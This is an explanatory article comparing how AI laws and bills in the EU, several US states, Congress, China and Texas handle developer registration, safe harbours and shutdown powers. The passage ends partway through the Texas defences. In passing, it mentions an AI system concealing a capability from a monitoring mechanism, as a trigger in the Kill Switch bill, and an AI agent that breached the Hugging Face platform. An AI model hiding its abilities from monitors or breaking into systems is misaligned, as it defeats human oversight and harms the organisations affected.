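# Registration, Safe Harbour and Shutdown Provisions in AI Law: The Design Options Compared

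## What the three provisions are and where the law stands

Registration, safe harbour and shutdown provisions recur in laws and bills on artificial intelligence. A registration provision requires a company to identify itself to a public body and provide specified information. A safe harbour protects a company from a particular legal consequence, such as a fine or a lawsuit, if it meets certain conditions. A shutdown provision requires a company to be able to stop an AI system, or lets the state order it to stop one. Legislators often discuss the three together, but each name covers several legal forms that work differently in practice.

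### The companies and the systems

A developer is the company that trains an AI model or builds an AI system. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general statute on AI, calls this company a "provider". Under the Act's definition, given in the European Commission's *Article 3* (an online copy of the Act's list of terms), a firm that has someone else build a system and then sells it under its own name is also a provider.

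A deployer is an organisation that uses someone else's AI system in its own work, such as a hospital that buys a tool for sorting emergency patients. Private, non-professional use does not count. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a pending federal bill, to "deploy" a model instead means to make it available to a third party, so the developer deploys it.

Frontier models are the most capable models of their time. Capability is hard to measure in a way that a court could use, so legislators use proxies, either the number of arithmetic operations used in training or the money spent on it. The FRONTIER Act sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), also pending, covers systems whose computing would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The EU's AI Act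 has a lower threshold than the FRONTIER Act. It presumes that a model above 10^25 operations belongs to its class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which is for models that can do a wide range of tasks and rank among the most capable. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that EU law also allows smaller models to be designated directly.

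These proxies become less reliable over time. If training methods improve, next year's model may have the same abilities with fewer operations and fall below a fixed threshold. The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise its threshold to exclude ordinary models that grow past it, but not lower it to cover capable models trained with fewer operations.

EU law classifies an AI system as "high-risk" according to what it is for. The category covers stand-alone systems for listed uses, including employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as the National Law Review summarises them. It also covers AI in products already subject to EU product-safety law, such as medical devices. A small program that ranks job applicants can therefore be high-risk, while a large language model is not until someone uses it to build a system for one of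 the listed uses.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model, which is probably the most important technical fact for shutdown rules. A company that runs a model only in its own data centres can stop it for everyone. Once it has published the weights, it can close its own service, but the copies on other people's machines keep running.

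### What each provision is for

A registration rule requires an AI developer to file its details with an authority, but the developer can carry on without waiting for approval. It works much like registering a car. The owner gives the authority a name, an address and the car's details, and gets a number plate that lets the police trace the owner if the car is later found at the scene of an accident. People often confuse registration with licensing, which requires a developer to wait for permission, just as a driver must pass a test before being allowed to drive. The EU already has a registration duty of this kind. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, developers must notify the Commission when they know that they are developing one of the most advanced models.

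The nearest parallel to a safe harbour is a building standard. A builder who makes a staircase to the published dimensions does not have to prove separately to the inspector that it is safe. A builder may use other dimensions, but must then show that they are safe. The AI Act applies this idea to high-risk systems through a "presumption of conformity". If a developer follows an official harmonised standard, the authorities presume that it has met the legal duty the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise. The standards are voluntary, though the European Commission calls them "decisive for legal certainty".

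Now suppose a visitor falls down the staircase and sues. Following the standard was enough to satisfy the inspector. Whether it should also defeat the visitor's claim is a separate and much more contentious decision, because the injured person would then bear the loss. The term "safe harbour" therefore means very little unless we know what it protects the company from.

Shutdown provisions resemble product recalls. A carmaker that discovers faulty brakes can recall the cars itself, or an authority can force it to. Either way, the recall depends on things the maker arranged long before, such as a record of who bought the cars. AI rules likewise distinguish shutdown capability, which is a company's technical ability to stop a system it controls, from a shutdown order, which is a public authority's binding instruction to stop or restrict one. An order to a company that never built the capability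 will not achieve much, at least not quickly. The AI Act borrows the term "recall" from product law and defines the recall of an AI system as any measure that aims to return it to the developer, take it out of service or disable its use.

The parallel breaks down because a shutdown can take effect much faster than a car recall. Owners bring in their cars over months and keep driving in the meantime, whereas a developer can cut off a hosted AI system for every customer at once, hospitals as well as fraudsters. This is a large part of the case for graduated measures short of full shutdown, such as slowing a model, disabling one ability or suspending some users.

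### Before or after harm, model or use

Some rules act before harm and some after it. A fire inspector can fine a building's owner for a locked emergency exit before anyone is hurt, while a damages suit can start only afterwards. Acting early burdens even companies that would never have hurt anyone, and forces the legislature to guess which precautions will matter. Acting late leaves that guess to the companies, who know their systems better, but it works only if the victim can prove the cause and the defendant can pay. For frontier models, the defendant's ability to pay looks doubtful. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from one incident, and there is no obvious upper limit.

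Registration clearly applies before harm occurs. Safe harbours are harder to classify, since a company earns the protection by what it does beforehand and uses it afterwards, when a regulator or claimant takes action against it. The AI Kill Switch Act is also mixed. It would require companies to maintain the ability to shut their systems down, whatever their record, but the Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. A covered incident need not involve harm. For example, it would include a system concealing one of its capabilities, outside a test, from a monitoring mechanism.

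The other choice is between regulating a model and regulating its use. One language model might have three customers, a hospital that sorts emergency patients with it, a bank that scores loan applicants, and a games studio that writes dialogue. A rule about use would cover the hospital and the bank but not the studio, and it would still apply if the hospital switched to a small, old model. A rule about the model would apply to the company that trained it, whatever its customers do. The case for model rules is strongest when the danger comes from an ability the model has wherever it is used, such as skill at breaking into computers. Unfair lending, by contrast, comes from how the bank uses the model. Shutting down the model would affect all three customers, while stopping the bank's use would leave the other two running.

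EU law regulates both general-purpose AI models and AI systems, and *Recital 97* of the EU AI Act gives legal certainty as the reason for defining them separately. US states have been moving towards separate rules for uses and for models. In May 2026 Colorado's legislature replaced its 2024 AI Act, the best-known broad law on high-risk uses, with a law about notice and disclosure before the Act had taken effect. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), a review by an advocacy group for startups, describes a turn towards narrow rules for single uses, such as insurance denials and therapy chatbots, while New York and Illinois followed California's template for frontier models. The distinction between models and uses may soon decide who is allowed to legislate. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from putting new duties on AI developers in three areas but would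 leave state rules for deployers and users in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

### How the three came together

In 2023 licensing was a respectable idea, even in the industry, and OpenAI openly argued for licensing powerful models. That September two US senators, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a one-page *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*. The framework would have required companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition. The same paragraph made this registration a licence, with conditions such as testing before release and incident reporting, so the two ideas were already being combined. The senators also wanted people harmed by AI to be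 able to sue, which is the opposite of a safe harbour.

In May of that year, Microsoft's *Governing AI* had proposed "safety brakes", like the emergency brakes in lifts and trains, for AI systems that control critical infrastructure such as power grids, water systems and city traffic. The government would define which systems needed them, and operators would have to test them regularly. Blumenthal and Hawley also used the phrase "safety brakes", but they meant telling people when AI makes a decision about them and giving them a right to human review.

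All three provisions appeared together in SB 1047, which the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. As introduced, the bill let a developer certify to a new state office that its planned model would not have dangerous capabilities, and so be exempt from most of the bill's duties. If the certificate turned out to be wrong, a developer that had acted in good faith still counted as complying, provided that it reported the mistake within 30 days and stopped running the model until it met the full duties. Developers without the exemption had to be able to carry out a full shutdown. Before passing the bill, the legislature removed the office and the exemption but kept the shutdown clause. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their cost and size without considering whether anyone used them in high-risk settings.

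Lighter laws followed, and CSIS found in 2026 that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contained a shutdown duty. It judged that the idea had lost traction. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, then revived it in Congress by introducing the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached the AI platform Hugging Face. Licensing also survives in the FRONTIER Act, which would license the independent organisations that assess the largest developers, but not the developers themselves.

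### Where each text stands

The AI Act's duties for listed high-risk uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in products under EU safety law now begin on 2 August 2028. The regulation's preamble attributes the delay to the late preparation of technical standards and the slow creation of national supervisory structures. The Commission had wanted the standards by August 2025, but the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed that date. The standards were meant to provide a safe harbour that would make the duties manageable, so the duties were postponed partly because the safe harbour was not ready.

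A high-risk system already on the market when its duties take effect has to meet them only if its design changes significantly afterwards, which gives developers some reason to release early. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

The start dates below for the three state frontier laws come from The Paypers, a payments news site, in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), and the Illinois signing date from the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Both federal bills will die if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. As of 5 December 2026:

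- EU AI Act: in force since 1 August 2024 and applying in stages. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, as the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* records, and the Commission has been able to enforce those for the most advanced models since 2 August 2026. High-risk duties follow on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.
- California SB 53, on transparency from frontier developers: in force since January 2026. Newsom signed it in September 2025.
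- California SB 813, on independent organisations that verify AI systems: enacted on 9 September 2026, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. The state's Government Operations Agency has to write the rules that will put it into practice.
- New York RAISE Act: enacted but not yet applying. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 in an amended form close to SB 53.
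- Illinois SB 315: enacted in July 2026 but not yet applying. It takes effect at the start of 2027, and its mandatory outside audits begin in 2028.
- AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917): pending. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026, and it is in the House Homeland Security Committee, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November.
- FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925): pending in two House committees since 23 July 2026, as LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records. Its co-sponsor Lori Trahan outlined a revision on 19 November, but by the end of that month no new bill text had followed.
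- UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill: pending. The government introduced it in the House of Commons in November 2025. It is a general cybersecurity bill, not an AI statute.
- California SB 1047: dead since Newsom's veto of 29 September 2024.

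## Registration, notification and licensing of developers

Legislators have used "register" to mean that a company gives a state its address, enters a product in a database, tells a regulator that a model has passed a certain size, or applies for permission to release something. These duties require very different amounts of information, and only a permission requirement lets the regulator decide whether a release goes ahead.

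### Listing the company: New York

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates a fairly pure example of a company register. The state opened the register's online portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new unit of the state's Department of Financial Services, runs the register.

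New York's RAISE Act requires only "large frontier developers" to register. Under the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), a frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. It is large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. According to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, buying an AI product does not make a business a developer, and a headquarters in another state does not exempt a company that develops, deploys or operates a frontier model partly in New York. California's SB 53 uses the same compute and revenue thresholds but has no register.

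What the developer files is a "disclosure statement", and nearly all of it concerns the company. Public.law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a copy of the section, lists the contents:

- the developer's legal identity and every name it trades under
- its principal address and the address of each office in New York
- its significant owners
- a first, second and third contact person for official inquiries

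A privately held developer must give New York the names of everyone with an ownership stake of 5% or more, and of anyone who held such a stake in the past five years. A publicly traded developer must name only holders of 50% or more, although US securities rules separately require holders of more than 5% of a listed company to report themselves. The section does not require developers to list their models, but DIGIT can add items to the form.

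A statement lasts two years. The developer must renew it sooner if the model changes owners or if the information in the statement changes materially. DIGIT publishes the names of the developers that have filed, but not their contact details, and charges them proportional shares of its running costs.

The section begins by prohibiting large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current statement and a paid share. Licensing statutes usually begin this way, but under this section DIGIT cannot turn a developer away because its model is dangerous or its safety work is poor. The developer only has to fill in the form and pay.

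A company that does not file faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, plus any assessments it owes. Over a full year the penalty comes to $365,000, or about 0.07% of the revenue of the smallest company the duty covers. Other penalties under the Act can be added. For other failures, such as not reporting a serious incident, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, so New York evidently regards a missing statement as a minor offence. The Paypers reported that when the portal opened, a state spokesperson declined to explain how the state would enforce the duty against unregistered companies.

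Large developers must also send DIGIT regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models. Under the department's current guidance, these are due within 30 days of the end of each quarter, though a developer can agree a different schedule with the office. DIGIT will probably learn far more about what the companies are doing from these summaries than from the statement. Sending them is a separate duty, and a register without it would give DIGIT little besides names, owners and telephone numbers.

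### Listing the product: the EU database

Article 49 of the EU AI Act requires a developer to register itself and each high-risk system intended for one of the Act's listed uses in an EU-wide database before putting the system on the market. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that public authorities must also register themselves, select the system and record its use before using it. If a private employer and a city's benefits office each buy a high-risk system, the database will hold the developers' entries for both systems but record only the city's use.

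Annex VIII of the Act lists the information the developer enters. For a high-risk system, this includes the developer's contact details, the system's trade name and intended purpose, a basic description of its data and operating logic, the countries where it is available, and whether it is still on sale. The developer also uploads its declaration of conformity, in which it takes responsibility for meeting the Act's requirements, and normally the instructions for use.

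Article 71 makes the Commission responsible for the database and opens most of it to the public free of charge. Systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see, and their entries contain less information. Developers of systems for critical infrastructure, such as power and water, register them nationally instead.

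The most disputed entries have been those for systems that are not high-risk. Article 6(3) lets a developer decide for itself that a system in a listed area poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. Software that rearranges every CV into one layout might qualify, but software that scores the applicants would not. The developer must still register the system. The Commission proposed to drop that duty, but the proposal "did not survive the legislative process" (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI omnibus final green light*, 2026).

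The legislators cut the form instead. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) deletes two items from it: the short summary of why the developer considers the system not to be high-risk, and the list of countries where it is available. The developer of the CV tool must still state which exemption it relies on. A rejected applicant can therefore find the claim but not the reasoning behind it. The developer must keep its full assessment on file, and national authorities can request it. (The cut was hasty enough to leave a loose end: Article 49 still refers to one of the deleted items.)

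This was a loss for journalists and campaign groups, who might have compared many developers' reasons and noticed the weak ones. It matters less to the authorities, who can use the database to pick systems for inspection. If they find that a developer misclassified a system to escape the Act's requirements, the developer faces fines.

It is not entirely clear when the duty to register begins. The Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 49 is in Section 5. *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, a summary by the Portuguese law firm Abreu Advogados, gives 2 August 2026 as the general date for provisions that did not already apply, so on a literal reading developers should already be registering. But Article 49 covers only systems that Section 1 classifies as high-risk, or would without the exemption, and Section 1 does not apply to the listed uses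 until 2 December 2027. The more sensible reading is that developers have nothing to register until then.

Once the duty applies, failing to register a high-risk system can cost a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower). National authorities can also order the developer to correct the omission, and can restrict or withdraw the system if the developer does not comply. New York's registration section has no equivalent power to withdraw a system.

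### Notifying that a model has crossed a threshold

The EU's second track, Article 52, covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, whatever their use. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the test for "high-impact capabilities", or of learning that it will. The Act presumes that a model has those capabilities if its training uses more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Companies plan large training runs months ahead, so the duty will often arise before training has finished.

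The notification must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the test. The developer may attach arguments that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks despite its size. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the model stays in the class if the Commission finds the arguments insufficient. The Commission can also designate a model without any notification, including after an alert from its scientific panel. The developer of a designated model can request a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

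The Commission must publish a list of the models in the class and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets. The information a developer submits about its training run does not automatically become public. A developer that breaks these rules can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Joining New York's register changes little for a company, which owes its other duties under the RAISE Act whether or not it has filed. A developer whose model falls in the EU's class takes on duties to evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. It therefore has a reason to dispute its classification that it would not have to dispute registration in New York. The Commission can also move the 10^25 threshold in either direction, by an act to which the Parliament and the Council may object, whereas the FRONTIER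 Act's threshold could only go up.

### China's filings

China's rules call the process filing, but for a public chatbot it is close to licensing. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, runs two related procedures, both in force.

China's older filing requirement comes from its provisions on recommendation algorithms, which took effect on 1 March 2022. They cover services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which can include news feeds and short-video apps. A company must file within ten working days after launching the service, submitting its name, the type of service and algorithm, a self-assessment report and a text for publication. The regulator has 30 working days to process a complete filing. It issues a number that the company must display, and publishes the entry. If a company refuses to correct a failure to file, the regulator can suspend updates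 to the service and fine the company between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. For a large platform, the fine is trivial and the suspension is the more serious penalty.

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, require a security assessment for public services that can influence public opinion. In practice, the company submits test results to the regulator's provincial office before launch and waits for a decision. Under a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024, developers need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and when staff check a random sample of 1,000 answers, at least 90% must be acceptable. Political content is among the categories tested. By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted 302 generative services. A business that only builds an app on an accepted model goes through a lighter local registration.

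So the same administration uses one word both for a filing made shortly after launch and for a review that a company must pass before launch. Unlike the Western thresholds, this one depends on whether the public uses the model, not on its size. Even a tiny model must go through the process if it chats with the public, while a huge one that a company uses only internally is exempt.

### Registering auditors: California's AB 1405

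California's AB 1405, a bill by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, places the duty to enrol on auditors of AI systems rather than developers. Under its 2025 text, auditors must enrol with the state's Government Operations Agency and pay a fee before they carry out audits that state law requires. The agency publishes information about the auditors and takes reports of misconduct. The bill is no longer pending because its legislative session closed on 31 August 2026, but whether it became law needs checking in the legislature's records.

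The idea deserves attention whatever happened to the bill. Illinois SB 315 and California's SB 813 both give private organisations a role in checking AI companies or their systems. The public has at least as much reason to know who these organisations are, and who has complained about them, as to know a developer's address.

### Asking permission

Hawley and Blumenthal's 2023 framework proposed a licence. Their later bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), is more careful. They introduced it in the Senate on 29 September 2025, and it is still pending.

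The text as introduced covers developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. They would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and, on request, provide the materials it needs, which can include source code, training data and model weights. Nobody could deploy such a system in interstate commerce without complying with these duties. The penalty would be at least $1 million for each day of violation, compared with $1,000 a day in New York for a missing statement.

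Strictly, this is still not a licence, because release depends on the developer's cooperation and not on passing a test. A developer could deploy a model that performed alarmingly, provided the developer had supplied everything the department wanted. In practice the difference might be small. If the department could keep asking for more material, and each unanswered request made deployment illegal, it would have a good deal of control over release dates without ever refusing permission. The bill also requires the department to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, which could include licensing. The testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

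The best argument for requiring a licence, rather than only registration or notification, comes from open-weight models. Nobody can recall published weights, so only a check before release can keep dangerous ones out of circulation. But a licensing office has to be able to judge a model's safety, and the methods for doing so are immature. A slow or overly cautious office would also protect companies that already hold licences from newer competitors. Registration avoids both problems but would not stop a dangerous release.

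### Two developers and four thresholds

Laws on frontier models rely mainly on four thresholds: 10^25 operations, 10^26 operations, $100 million in compute costs and $500 million in revenue. Two hypothetical companies show how differently these thresholds classify developers.

Harrow sells access to a closed model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and its revenue last year was $6 billion. Linden, which has 40 employees and revenue of $12 million, trained a model with 2 × 10^25 operations and published the weights.

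To compare dollars with operations, we need a price. If one chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, then 10^25 operations take about 6.9 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million. At that rate, Harrow's run cost about $417 million and Linden's about $28 million.

| Rule | Test | Harrow | Linden |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 (in force) | More than 10^25 operations | Must notify | Must notify |
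| New York registration (from 1 January 2027) | More than 10^26 operations and more than $500 million revenue | Must register | No duty |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (pending) | More than 10^26 operations | Covered | Not covered |
| AI Kill Switch Act (pending) | Compute worth more than $100 million | Covered | Not covered |

Neither company appears in the EU database for its model alone, but each would have to register there if it sold a high-risk system built on the model, such as a tool that scores job applicants.

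Publishing its model's weights would not exempt Linden from notification under the EU AI Act. The Act relieves open-source models of some documentation duties, but not if they pose systemic risk, and Article 52 has no exemption for them. Linden would have to notify the Commission and then argue that its model is unusually harmless for its size. This would be harder for Linden's 40 people than for Harrow, which is the best objection to the low European threshold. However, the Commission would at least know that Linden exists, while New York would not.

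If Linden then raises money from investors and trains a bigger model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, at a cost of about $167 million, it is a frontier developer in New York. It must give the state basic transparency reports and notice of critical incidents, but it does not have to register because its revenue, which has risen to $80 million, is too low. The version of the RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 would have treated Linden as a large developer because it counted spending on compute above $100 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The final version, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, uses California's revenue threshold instead, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

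Revenue is a decent measure of who can afford a compliance department, but it is a poor guide to who might train a dangerous model, because a laboratory can spend billions of its investors' money before it has any customers.

The amendment also removed a test for models made by distillation, which means training a small model on a large one's outputs to give it similar abilities. Under the December 2025 text, a distilled model counted as a frontier model if its compute cost exceeded $5 million. Suppose Linden spends $8 million distilling Harrow's model and uses 6 × 10^24 operations. The result might be nearly as capable as the original, yet it now falls below every threshold in the table. (Linden would have escaped the old law's main duties anyway, unless its total spending on frontier models had passed $100 million.) The Commission could still designate the model based on its capabilities,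 which shows why it is useful to keep a route into the class that does not depend on compute.

Fine-tuning, where a company trains someone else's model further, is another awkward case. New York counts the original and later training together when deciding whether a *model* is a frontier model, but a frontier *developer* must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. If Linden downloads a rival's model trained with 10^26 operations and adds 10^24 of its own, it has a frontier model but is not a frontier developer. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines have a similar effect. As a rule of thumb, they treat a company that modifies a model as its new developer only if it uses more than a third of the original compute.

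Whether the dollar or the compute threshold is stricter also depends on the price of computing. At $2 a chip-hour, $100 million buys about 7.2 × 10^25 operations, so the dollar test is stricter than a threshold of 10^26 operations. Below about $1.44 a chip-hour, the same money buys more than 10^26 operations, and the dollar test becomes the looser one. As prices fall, a fixed dollar threshold exempts ever larger models, while a fixed compute threshold covers more companies, including some whose models are no longer remarkable. Neither continues to single out the few most capable models, as a legislator would want.

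### Is a register worth having?

When a model does something alarming, officials need the legal name of the company responsible and a person there who will answer. Registration gives them both in advance. New York's three contacts serve this purpose, since looking for them during an incident would waste hours. Registration also makes one kind of breach easy to prove, because officials only have to check whether a statement is on file, whereas lawyers can argue for years over whether a safety framework was adequate.

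The problem with New York's list is that officials could easily find the companies on it, such as OpenAI, without help. In August 2026 the AI Office, the European Commission unit that supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Andreas Mätzler, gives 24 August. One set, on safety and security, reportedly went to developers of some of the most advanced models. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the office. The Act does not require notification for ordinary general-purpose models, so the office evidently found most of these companies without a register.

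A register saves more time when the company is little known. That favours the EU's notification rule, which covers firms like Linden, over New York's, which does not. Even under the EU rule, open weights limit the benefit. Linden can be contacted and can explain its model, but the problem may come from an unregistered person running a copy.

Critics call registration paper compliance that makes no system safer, and this is largely true of the forms alone. A list of owners and addresses does not reduce any risk, and New York's penalty for ignoring the requirement is small. Supporters reply that registration helps enforce other duties, such as quarterly risk summaries, and helps officials inspect systems that claim an exemption from the EU's high-risk rules. That argument is persuasive only where someone reads the filings. DIGIT is better placed to do so than many registries because it has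 dedicated funding from developers and will review their safety frameworks with a new research centre at Binghamton University.

The fear that registration will drift into licensing is better founded than its critics sometimes admit. China's regulator uses the same word for a notice after launch and for a review before it. New York's section begins as a prohibition and lets DIGIT decide what else the statement must contain, so a later administration could demand so much that completing the form became an obstacle. A legislature can prevent this fairly easily by making a filing take effect on receipt, fixing the required contents in the statute, and punishing late filing with a fine without making the model itself illegal. New York did none of these things fully. The EU's Article 49 comes closer, since Annex VIII fixes the contents and no official has to approve an entry, although an authority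 can eventually take an unregistered system off the market.

Developers also object that registers expose secrets. Details of a training run would help competitors, and a list of named staff would help anyone trying to trick their way into a laboratory that holds valuable weights. Publishing only part of what developers file answers most of this objection. The EU protects trade secrets when it publishes the names of models with systemic risk, and New York leaves contact details off its published list. New York's section does not expressly withhold anything else, however, and private investors with 5% stakes might have wanted their names withheld too.

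Secrecy can also harm the people an AI system is used on. The closed part of the EU database covers policing, migration and border control, where a wrong result can lead to an arrest or a refused asylum claim. The people affected have the least choice about the system, and they often have the most reason to know that it exists. Police have sound operational reasons to hide how a tool works, but it is much harder to justify hiding from the public that they have one.

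## Safe harbours against the regulator

Safe harbours can protect companies against public enforcers, such as a US state attorney general or the European Commission, or against injured people who sue for damages. Protection against enforcers is easier to justify because it does not take compensation away from victims. It still reduces deterrence, and how much depends on the safe harbour's legal form.

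### Five forms, weakest first

| Form | What the enforcer must prove | What the company must prove | Effect if it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitigation | The violation | Its good conduct | Still in breach, but a smaller fine |
| Cure period | Nothing yet: it names the violation and waits | That it fixed the violation in time | No case |
| Affirmative defence | The violation | Every part of the defence | No liability |
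| Rebuttable presumption | That the company broke the duty anyway | That it met the condition for the presumption | No liability unless the enforcer rebuts it |
| Deemed compliance | That the company does not qualify, or failed the substitute rule | That it comes under the substitute rule | The original duty drops out of the case |

Mitigation can reduce the penalty for a violation without excusing the violation. When the Commission fines the developer of a general-purpose model, Article 101 of the AI Act requires it to take account of commitments the developer made in a code of practice. The developer is still in breach, and the Commission can still require changes.

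A cure period requires the enforcer to write to a company before suing and give it time to fix the problem. Texas and Colorado both allow 60 days. This suits honest mistakes, but it gives companies little reason to look for problems themselves, because if a fault is cheap to fix, the cheapest plan is to wait for the letter.

An affirmative defence and a presumption lead to different results when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a lender says that it tested its credit model for bias, but it has lost the records and nobody can tell whether it did. The lender loses if the testing is part of an affirmative defence, because it had to prove the point, but the attorney general loses if the lender has already earned a presumption of reasonable care by other means. Under deemed compliance, the testing would matter only if the substitute rule also required it.

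Companies might well rank these forms differently. A firm that can fix most faults within a week would probably prefer a cure period, which keeps it out of court, to a defence that it would have to prove in court.

### What European standards and codes are worth

Under Article 40 of the AI Act, following a standard creates a presumption of conformity only if a European standards body has adopted the standard at the Commission's request and the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption extends only to the requirements that the standard covers, so a developer that follows a standard on accuracy still has to show by other means that its training data were suitable. An international standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, on how organisations manage AI, creates no presumption by itself, however widely companies use it.

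The presumption also spares some developers an outside assessment. A company that makes a biometric system can do its own assessment if it applies harmonised standards in full. Otherwise it must use an independent certifier, which the Act calls a notified body. If the standards bodies fail to produce the standards, the Commission can adopt "common specifications", which carry the same presumption.

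National authorities can rebut the presumption by showing that the system does not meet the Act's requirements. The Act provides for this by requiring an authority that finds a non-compliant system to report, among other things, whether a defect in the standard was the cause. The presumption has no effect until the postponed high-risk duties begin to apply.

Developers of general-purpose models have a weaker safe harbour. The Commission's original request to the standards bodies covered high-risk systems, so these developers rely on a code of practice instead. Article 53 lets a developer use the code to "demonstrate compliance" with its duties on documentation and copyright until a harmonised standard exists. Article 55 does the same for the extra duties on models with systemic risk. Article 56 governs the drafting and review of the code. The Commission published the code in July 2025. On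 1 August, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that the code was adequate.

A developer that follows the code offers this as evidence of compliance, and the Commission judges whether the evidence is good enough. Once a harmonised standard exists, a developer that follows it will be presumed to comply, so the Commission will have to show that the developer fell short.

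A developer that neither follows the code nor meets a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Meta refused to sign the code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. According to the Commission's 2025 guidelines, it concentrates on checking that signatories keep to the code, while other developers can expect more requests for information and for access to their models. The lighter scrutiny may be worth more to a developer than the mitigation clause, since an investigation can be expensive even when it ends without a fine.

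Regulatory sandboxes offer a third protection. Under Article 57, a company and a national authority agree on a plan for testing the company's system. If the company keeps to the plan and its conditions, and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, authorities may not fine it for infringing the Act. If the regulators for other laws, such as data protection law, also took part and gave guidance, the protection from fines covers those laws too. The authority can still stop the test if it finds a serious risk that the company cannot reduce.

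The company also stays liable for damage to third parties. Suppose a start-up tests a triage tool in a hospital and the tool puts a patient with a heart attack at the back of the queue. If the start-up followed the plan, it pays no fine, but the patient can still claim damages.

Texas also has a sandbox. Participants can test without some state licences, and the attorney general may not pursue them for violations during the test, according to Mondaq's *Texas Enacts Sweeping AI Law*. However, the core prohibitions of the Texas AI statute still apply to participants, as Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation* explains.

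### Texas: a defence for companies that find their own violations

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It prohibits a short list of mostly intentional acts, such as deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage someone to harm themselves. The attorney general must give 60 days' notice before suing. If the company fixes the violation in that time, documents the fix and changes its policies to prevent a repeat, the attorney general cannot sue. This protection applies even to companies that break the law knowingly or repeatedly.

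Lawyers often describe TRAIGA as protecting any company that follows the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards laboratory. Greenberg Traurig's *TRAIGA*, a law firm's summary, lists this as a defence in its own right. The statute's wording, in the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025), is narrower. A court may not find a defendant liable if the defendant *discovers* the violation in one of four ways:

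- feedback from a developer, deployer or anyone else who believes there is a violation
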